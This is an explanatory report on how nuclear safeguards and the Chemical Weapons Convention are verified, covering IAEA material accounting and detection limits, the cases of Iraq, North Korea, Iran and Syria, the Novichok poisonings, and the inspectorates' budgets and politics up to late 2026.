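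Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera above a storage pond records whether anyone has moved the fuel. Inspectors can then trust an earlier measurement without repeating it, which they call continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure the material again, and if some is missing, they may never find out where it went.

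Inspectors also check the accounts in person. They compare the ledger with the operating records, count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a government might try to fool them, such as overstating how much material the plant threw away, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during the visit. To catch false entries, the agency matches each shipment in one country's reports with the receipt in another's, so a government that invents an export would also need the other country to report a false receipt.

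### How much can go missing

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It bases its timeliness goals on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
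|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

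The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's glossary. Lyman (2005) gives the timeliness goals in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and adds that the agency may relax them for countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. The conversion times assume that the government has already built and tested everything else needed for the bomb. A month is too long for such a government, because it could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the goal requires anyone to notice.

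For the largest plants, measurement error is a bigger problem than time. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. If one handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the uncertainty in its annual balance is 1 per cent, which the IAEA considers achievable for this type of plant, the margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 40 kg missing in the earlier example would be enough for five bombs but would still fall within that margin.

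Because of this error, the IAEA has to set its alarm threshold at 1.645 times the margin, or about 132 kg, if it accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of years. A government that took 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than one that took nothing. The IAEA could be 95 per cent sure of detecting a theft only if the amount stolen were at least twice the threshold, about 263 kg. The physicist Marvin Miller made the same kind of calculation in 1990 for the plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kg, more than 30 bombs' worth. With monthly balances, the detectable loss in any one month would fall to about 22 kg if the error stayed at 1 per cent of the material passing through. But the plant might have to stop and clean out its pipes every month, and a thief could still take a little each time.

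The significant quantities may also be too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a skilled designer could make a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, with 3 kg of plutonium. At 3 kg each, the 80 kg margin would be enough for 26 bombs.

Real plants have had gaps of this size. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was missing from the accounts of a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai, most likely as dust stuck inside the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the dust, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the gap public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment and reduced the gap to less than 10 kg. In Britain, a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked for about eight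 months before anyone noticed, releasing liquid that contained about 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed part of the building. The plant's material accountants noticed the problem before its safety staff did, but far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longtime critic of reprocessing, concludes from such cases that the agency cannot meet its own goals at these plants. He is right about the accounting, but a thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, radiation detectors and, at the largest plants, round-the-clock inspectors. None of these gaps led to evidence that anyone had taken plutonium for a weapon. The problem also affects few countries, because most countries with reactors have no reprocessing plant.

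### What Iraq hid

These methods protect only material that inspectors know about. The safeguards agreements of the 1970s concentrated on declared plants because governments such as West Germany's feared that inspectors would get in the way of their nuclear industries or leak their commercial secrets. *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of university lecture slides, says inspectors got into the habit of not asking too many questions, but calls this an over-generalisation.

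Inspections failed to detect a secret programme in Iraq to enrich uranium, which employed thousands of people. Iraq had been a party to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Some of the secret work had gone on at the same site, in buildings that inspectors did not visit. They discovered the programme after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. The Iraqis had mainly used huge electromagnets, a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as wasteful. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries taking the equipment away.

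Iraq had not needed to falsify its accounts to do this. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it did plan to divert safeguarded reactor fuel to make one bomb quickly, but the war interrupted the plan. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked whether a country's declarations were correct, and now it also had to check whether they were complete.

The IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 in 1993. The agency could make some changes under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles on the cloth, which can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator admits. The agency put the changes that needed each government's consent into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplement to a country's safeguards agreement.

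A country that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of nuclear equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples elsewhere to look for secret work. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It may then carry out fewer routine checks.

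The Additional Protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but Egypt has not, and Iran signed but never ratified it. Even where it applies, inspectors need some idea of where to look. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards admitted the protocol would not guarantee that inspectors would find every secret plant.

### Controls on suppliers

Exporters can also make a secret programme harder by refusing to sell the materials and equipment it requires. The treaty forbids parties to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without the bomb unless safeguards cover the material. India exposed the weakness of the early rules in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group,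 which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them.

Iraq had bought much of its equipment from Western companies, often as ordinary industrial machinery. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore extended its lists to dual-use goods such as high-strength steel and the electrical converters that control a centrifuge's speed. It also agreed that a country without a recognised right to nuclear weapons should accept safeguards on all its nuclear material before it could buy a reactor.

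These controls rely on a bottleneck that chemical and biological weapons mostly lack. Few companies can make a good centrifuge rotor, and thousands of rotors have little use except to enrich uranium. But the group's rules are not a treaty, and members can change them, as they did in 2008 when they exempted India from the safeguards condition at Washington's urging. Smugglers also got round the controls. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of workshops and dealers in several countries. In 2003 American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia to Libya, which gave up its programme soon afterwards. Export controls did not stop all of these countries, but they slowed them down and gave intelligence agencies purchases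 to watch.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT, announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb. In 1992 it told IAEA inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but their samples showed that it had done so several times. When the IAEA demanded access to two sites that probably held the resulting waste, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice under a deal with the United States that collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had detected the breach from very little material more than a decade before the test, but other governments could not agree on how to make North Korea stop.

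Iran has stayed in the treaty, but inspectors now know far less about its nuclear material than they did in early 2025. A 2015 deal had limited Iran's enrichment and given inspectors extra access. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the weapon-grade level of 90 per cent. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing.

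The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was then known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They also caused inspectors to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. The last estimate was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should verify such material every month but have not been able to since the bombing, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency does not even know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it for the first time on the day the strikes began.

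In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, following a memorandum on ending a second round of fighting that had begun in February, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By late November inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Iran told the IAEA monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of the attacked sites unless the IAEA condemned the strikes, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026). In September, members of parliament had submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal,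 submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

The strikes made Iran's uranium harder to track, whatever they did to its centrifuges. Both sides can use this history to support their case. The United States and its European allies can point to ten bombs' worth of uranium that nobody outside Iran can locate. Iran can answer that declaring its plants did not protect them from attack, and that a precise account of its remaining uranium would help anyone planning another strike. Governments considering the Additional Protocol will have noticed the second point too.

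### The Review Conference of 2026

The dispute over Iran also dominated the Review Conference in New York in April and May 2026. The United States insisted that the final document include the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and complained that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference's president decided not to put the text to the parties, according to the Arms Control Association. He then asked them to agree at least on improvements to the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

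Even if the parties had agreed on a text, it would have asked little of the countries with nuclear weapons. During the talks, the five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or rely on them less. Most countries without nuclear weapons wanted the five to resume disarmament talks urgently, but the last draft called only for "constructive dialogue". Other parties did defeat an American attempt to remove the text's support for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

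The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that great-power rivalry is eroding the cooperation the NPT has depended on. The conference only partly supports this, because the nuclear powers still cooperated to protect their own arsenals but no longer reliably worked together against newcomers. The drafters dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected, even though Moscow had helped in 1967 to write the treaty that North Korea later broke.

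## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every party, unlike the NPT, which allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia had to destroy their chemical weapons like any other party, and the same inspectors visit chemical plants in Texas and in Belgium. Governments took 24 years to negotiate the convention.

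### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so for them it was only a promise not to use gas first. The Protocol had no inspectors. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries were parties. The Security Council responded to Iraq's attacks with statements of condemnation.

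Talks on a full ban began in Geneva in 1968 and at first covered chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because a ban on them looked easier to agree. Governments agreed the biological weapons ban in 1972 and promised in it to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Those negotiations stalled over inspections, which the United States demanded and the Soviet Union refused. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would let any party demand an inspection almost anywhere in another party's territory, at short notice and with no right of refusal. Critics suspected that the United States was counting on a Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of such inspections in August 1987. American officials then had to think harder about what foreign inspectors might see at secret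 American sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for limits on the inspections it had proposed.

In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, the foreign ministers of the two largest holders, the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and to visit each other's storage and production sites. In June 1990 President Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The 1990 agreement never came into force, because the two sides did not settle the details of inspection and the wider treaty superseded it. But the two countries together held well over 90 per cent of the chemical weapons that states later declared, and other governments could now see that both were willing to give up most of theirs.

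The Gulf War of 1991, in which coalition troops faced an army known to have nerve agents, made the talks more urgent. That May, Bush dropped the American demands to keep the right to retaliate with gas, and to hold on to 2 per cent of the US stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Australia put forward a complete draft in March 1992, according to the records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that ran the talks. The conference finished the text that September, and 130 countries signed it in Paris in January 1993.

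### Chemical companies and trial inspections

Chemical companies had reasons to fear the treaty, since foreign inspectors might leave with trade secrets and a visit could interrupt production. But they also had a reputation to repair. Western firms had sold Iraq equipment and ingredients for its chemical weapons, and early in 1989 the press exposed a German company that had helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta. In September 1989, in the same week as the Wyoming meeting, officials and company representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where the industry declared its support for a ban.

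Company experts then advised the negotiators on which chemicals to list, what a plant could reasonably report and how to protect confidential information. Governments also held trial inspections at their own plants from the late 1980s to learn what inspectors needed to see. British officials practised at military sites and found that hosts could cover sensitive equipment and still show that a building contained no chemical weapons. Spain submitted a report on a trial challenge inspection in June 1992, three months before the text was final.

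The industry's support mattered again when the United States Senate debated ratification. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and the main American trade association estimated that its members could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not ratify. The association had an obvious interest in a high figure, but its support for the treaty meant that senators who opposed it on behalf of business were disagreeing with the industry itself. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997.

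The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, and any 65 countries would do. These conditions were debated during the talks, according to a paper published at the time by IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify in October 1996, which set the start for 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States and Russia, the two largest holders of chemical weapons, had joined. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate and no Americans among the inspectors. It ratified four days before the start, and Russia followed in November. The rule risked starting the ban without the countries that held most of the world's chemical weapons. Requiring particular countries to ratify has its own risk. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and thirty years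 later it is still not in force.

### A definition based on purpose

Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless a party holds them for a purpose that the convention allows, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The treaty text on OMB.report defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, regardless of its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Precursors are the ingredients for making toxic chemicals.

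The allowed purposes, which NACWC reproduces, include industry, farming, research and medicine. A party may also work on protection against chemical weapons, and its armed forces may use chemicals in ways that do not rely on their toxicity, for example as rocket fuel. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

Under the convention, a waterworks can keep 50 tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an air force puts it into cylinders to drop on a town. Quantity also matters. A defence laboratory can justify a few grams of sarin for testing gas masks, but not ten tonnes.

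A recent case shows why negotiators did not rely on a list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin on none of the convention's lists. It comes from a South American frog, and chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for painkillers. The head of the inspectorate replied, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people is banned, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. Because the governments had carried out the analyses themselves, this reply settled only the legal question and did not establish who had poisoned Navalny.

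Like the biological weapons ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its intended purpose. An inspector at a pesticide plant can measure what is in the tanks but has to infer what the owners mean to do with it. The convention also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with a permitted purpose, which helps because an inspector can compare an amount with the use a party claims for it.

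### What a plant must declare

For inspections, the convention lists the most relevant chemicals in three schedules, according to their danger as weapons and how much industry uses them. A further class covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because the same equipment could make nerve agents. The amounts in the table are per year, and the inspection figures come from the OPCW's 2026 statement.

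| Class | Examples | A party must declare a plant that makes | Inspectors may visit a plant that makes | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | More than 100 grams | Any amount that requires a declaration | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 49 |
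| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Solvents, dyes, many pesticides | More than 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes | 130 |

The limits for Schedule 2 also apply to plants that process or consume the chemicals. The rules for Schedule 1 are far stricter because these chemicals have almost no commercial use. Each party may have no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for permitted purposes. Only 24 countries have declared a Schedule 1 facility, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025).

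The thresholds for other organic chemicals come from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the part of the convention that sets out how inspections work. A Schedule 2 plant becomes open to inspection at ten times the amount at which it has to file a declaration. For a Schedule 3 plant, the inspection threshold is less than seven times the declaration threshold, and for most organic plants the two are the same. NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the tenfold ratio as a general rule, but it applies only to Schedule 2.

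The convention also limits how many visits a country has to accept. For Schedule 3 plants and other organic plants together, the yearly maximum is

3 + 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 20 such sites may receive at most four inspections, enough to cover a fifth of them, while a country with 1,000 sites may receive at most 20, enough to cover 2 per cent. The cap spreads the burden evenly among governments but gives the countries with the largest chemical industries the thinnest coverage.

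### One plant from declaration to report

Suppose a company in England makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, which it sells to ink manufacturers, and 900 tonnes of ordinary solvents. Both amounts are above the limits, so the company has to report them to the government office that handles the convention in Britain. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a set of instructions for companies, requires a yearly declaration from any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. For the thiodiglycol, the company also states what it was for, how much it exported and how much it expects to make next year. The government sends the figures to the OPCW by the end of March.

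Forty tonnes is four times the inspection threshold for this chemical. When the OPCW selects the plant, it gives the British government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The inspectors first receive a briefing of up to three hours on safety and the plant's layout, and then have up to four days to inspect the plant. According to UK government (2016) guidance, they are there to verify the declaration and confirm that the plant's activities are consistent with the convention.

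The inspectors begin with the company's records, as nuclear inspectors do. The company had 3 tonnes in stock on 1 January and has since made 40 and sold 38, so its tanks should contain 5. They contain 4.9, which is close enough because the gauges are accurate to a few per cent. The inspectors check some of the sales against invoices. They also walk round the plant looking for things that an ink supplier would not need, such as reactors built for much more corrosive chemicals or unusually powerful ventilation.

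Inspectors can also take samples and analyse them with a portable instrument, which the OPCW can set to recognise only chemicals relevant to the convention, so that the company's other products stay secret. They rarely take samples. The OPCW planned six sampling missions among its 200 industry inspections in 2025 and carried out all six, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

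Before leaving, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the company and British officials. They write a confidential factual report within ten days, Britain can add comments, and the report reaches the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the visit. If 4 tonnes had been missing and the company could not explain why, the inspectors would have recorded the gap, and the director-general would have asked the British government to account for it. If Britain failed to do so, the matter would go to the OPCW's Executive Council. The 41 elected governments on the council, rather than the inspectors, would decide whether the facts amounted to a breach.

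Inspectors on a visit like this one would find a company diverting part of its declared output, but they would learn nothing about an undeclared workshop ten miles away.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

The convention allows any party to demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, including undeclared sites, and the other party cannot refuse. This challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accused government nor its accuser can vote.

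The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their landing, it has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 36 hours it has to take the inspectors to the perimeter. It can then argue about access, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their landing. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

Four and a half days is enough time to move a few drums of chemicals, but it is less likely to be enough to remove all traces from a production building. Lorries leaving the site would also attract attention.

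Inside, the hosts can use managed access, a set of rules for protecting secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. They may put away documents, cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. They may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random and visit only those. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way. For instance, if the inspectors want to know whether a covered object is a tank for nerve agent, the hosts might lift a corner of the cover or let them measure the object.

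Suppose that a missile factory has 50 rooms, three of which contain equipment for filling shells with gas. Inspectors who choose ten rooms at random have a 50.4% chance of missing all three. Real inspectors would do better, because they would also have samples from drains and air vents, and they would know from the accusation roughly what to look for. Even so, restricting their access makes them more likely to miss a violation.

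No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still trains for them, and its annual report on 2024 records no requests that year (OPCW, 2025). A government with suspicions has several reasons to hold back. It may have to reveal how it learned about a site, an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. After almost thirty years without a request, the first would also be a diplomatic event in itself.

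The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria, the one government that inspectors have since caught with a large hidden programme. Syria cheated for eleven years while any party could have demanded an inspection. Defenders of the procedure can still say that it deters cheating without being used, and the absence of requests cannot prove or disprove that.

### An inspectorate short of money

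The convention has 193 parties, and four states have not joined. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The OPCW lists roughly 5,000 plants large enough to inspect, most of them ordinary organic chemical plants. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years.

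Inspectors spend more time on the more dangerous chemicals. In 2024 a Schedule 2 inspection took an average of 18 inspector-days, compared with eight for an ordinary organic plant, based on totals in the OPCW's annual report. The OPCW carried out 229 inspections that year, including those at sites connected with old, abandoned or former chemical weapons programmes.

The parties approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The budget covers 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, the latter being the OPCW's target before the pandemic. When it was approved, 32 parties were behind with their contributions. The organisation's reserve is enough for about five weeks of work, and late payments had already emptied it in October 2025.

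The situation worsened in 2026. In November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that the OPCW was missing about €21 million, a quarter of its yearly budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that most of the shortfall came from the United States, the largest contributor. Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December. No party can veto a routine inspection, but a large contributor that wants to weaken the inspectorate can get a similar result by not paying.

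### Destroying what states declared

Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and an eighth state declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The eighth asked the OPCW not to name it, but outside experts identify it as South Korea. The eight also declared 417,833 empty shells, bombs and other items. Fourteen states declared 97 plants for making chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to civilian work, according to the OPCW's annual report.

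Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while weapons were being destroyed. They counted the weapons as workers brought them in, sampled their contents and watched the process on cameras. Verifying destruction is much easier than looking for hidden weapons, because the state has already declared what it has and, like the inspectors, wants the total to reach zero. The evidence that declared stockpiles were destroyed is about as strong as any in arms control.

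The destruction of the stockpiles ran very late. The convention set a deadline of April 2007 and allowed an extension of up to five years. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in September 2017, and the United States in July 2023. Russia had relied on foreign money to build its destruction plants. In the United States, people who lived near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress told the army to develop other methods for Kentucky and Colorado. In 2011, when it was clear that both countries would miss even the extended deadline, the other parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let them continue with extra reporting. The parties could have treated the delay as a breach, but punishing the two countries would not have destroyed the weapons any sooner.

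Some older weapons remain. Japanese troops left large numbers of chemical shells in China in 1945, and Japan has to pay for their removal. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared, according to the OPCW.

### Syria under Assad

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American count. United Nations inspectors already in Damascus confirmed the use of sarin. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia in September on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country by ship in June 2014, while the civil war continued. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared (OPCW 2026).

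Threats, a deal between two great powers and the OPCW's work together removed most of Syria's chemical stockpile in nine months. But inspectors soon found evidence that did not fit Syria's declaration, including traces of undeclared agents. From 2014 onwards, they drew up a list of 26 unresolved issues, and Syria kept changing its explanations. By March 2026 they had settled only seven. The other 19 involve potentially large amounts of agents and munitions that Syria never declared or that inspectors could not verify.

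Syrian forces meanwhile went on using chemical weapons. Helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine, a chemical that Syria was free to own, and in April 2017 an aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, killing more than 80 people. At first, the OPCW's fact-finding teams could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them, so in 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations. Investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for others. Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed the investigation's renewal in 2017.

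In June 2018 the parties bypassed the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself, according to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The new investigators need "reasonable grounds" for a conclusion, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Their fifth report, published in January 2026, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on caves near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

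The most bitter dispute concerned Douma, where 43 people died in April 2018. Two former OPCW inspectors challenged the organisation's finding that attackers had probably used chlorine, and Russia and Syria cited their objections as proof of manipulation. OPCW investigators later re-examined the evidence, considered other explanations and blamed the Syrian air force. Inspectors had reached the site two weeks after the attack, so they had to rely partly on measurements, witnesses and computer models, which left critics more to dispute than a prompt visit would have.

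Governments did far less than the findings might have justified. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 and bombed other sites with Britain and France in 2018, both times within days of an attack and before the OPCW had finished its work. The strongest step within the convention came in April 2021, when the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, which they had never done to any member before. By then, almost seven years had passed since inspectors began to question Syria's declaration, and Assad still did not complete it after the suspension.

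### The search after Assad's fall

After Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors could for the first time check their suspicions on the ground. The OPCW (2025) told its Executive Council that by July 2025 they had "no doubt" that his government had tried to mislead them. The new government let inspectors interview scientists from the old programme and handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages of documents. Inspectors now think that more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme. They visited 20 of these between March 2025 and March 2026. Landmines, unrest around Latakia and a lack of money have slowed the work.

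Even a government that wants to help can lose evidence. In August 2025 former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials reported that someone had removed them on 24 December and destroyed them at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them. The government promised an investigation.

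The parties restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Their decision reflected trust in the new government more than progress on the outstanding issues, 19 of which were still open in March. The following month, inspectors verified the destruction of the 42 undeclared bombs. Deutsch reports that the shortage of money may now interrupt this work. The parties chose to fund most of it through voluntary contributions and allotted it only €438,498 in the 2026 budget.

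The inspectorate doubted Syria's declaration from early on, despite having little access and facing a hostile government, and evidence found since has confirmed those doubts. But for ten years it could not find the hidden weapons, and it gained access to the sites only after rebels overthrew the government.

### Novichok

In March 2018, someone smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the same substance. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Five months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, but Russia had never declared its Novichoks.

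Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. OPCW experts collected their own samples and confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent and its high purity. They did not say who had made it, because Britain had not asked them to find out. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence after its own investigation, and Britain and more than 20 allies expelled about 150 Russian officials. Russia denied any involvement. Britain could have demanded a challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory, but a few grams of nerve agent are easy to hide, and a visit that found nothing would have helped Russia.

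In 2019 the parties added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first time they had amended the convention's lists of chemicals since it came into force. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) reflects the change. Russia agreed after the parties also accepted additions that it had proposed. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but now a party also had to declare any that it made.

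In August 2020 an attacker used another Novichok on Navalny, who recovered in a Berlin hospital. The OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that was similar to those on the new list but was not itself listed. The European Union imposed sanctions on six Russian officials. In October 2021, 45 parties used the convention's consultation procedure to put questions to Russia, which replied with questions of its own. The convention gave them no way to force an answer short of a challenge inspection.

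### Ukraine and Sudan

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Most of the allegations concern riot control agents such as tear gas. Using tear gas in war is banned partly because it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into the open, where shells and bullets can reach them.

The OPCW has made three technical visits to Ukraine and published its reports between November 2024 and June 2025. In each case, two laboratories working separately found the tear gas CS in grenades or soil from the front line. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and the OPCW checked that nobody had tampered with them on the way. According to an OPCW statement of November 2025, Ukraine had asked only what the chemicals were, so the OPCW did not investigate who had used them. Russia requested a visit of its own in July 2025, and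 in March 2026 Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the terms.

The evidence suggests more than the inspectorate has found. CS on a battlefield is good evidence that somebody broke the convention, and the place where a grenade fell may point to one side. But police forces worldwide own CS legally, and the OPCW does not routinely inspect their stocks. In May 2024 the United States went further than the inspectors and accused Russia of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking gas listed in Schedule 3. Russia denied it. In November 2023 Russia had failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council, which reduced its influence, but the allegations continued to multiply.

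The parties could extend the power to assign blame from Syria to Ukraine, but have not done so. The 2018 decision set up investigators for Syria alone, and the OPCW says a similar system for any other country would require a new decision. Without such a decision, it can offer expertise to a government investigating an attack on its own territory.

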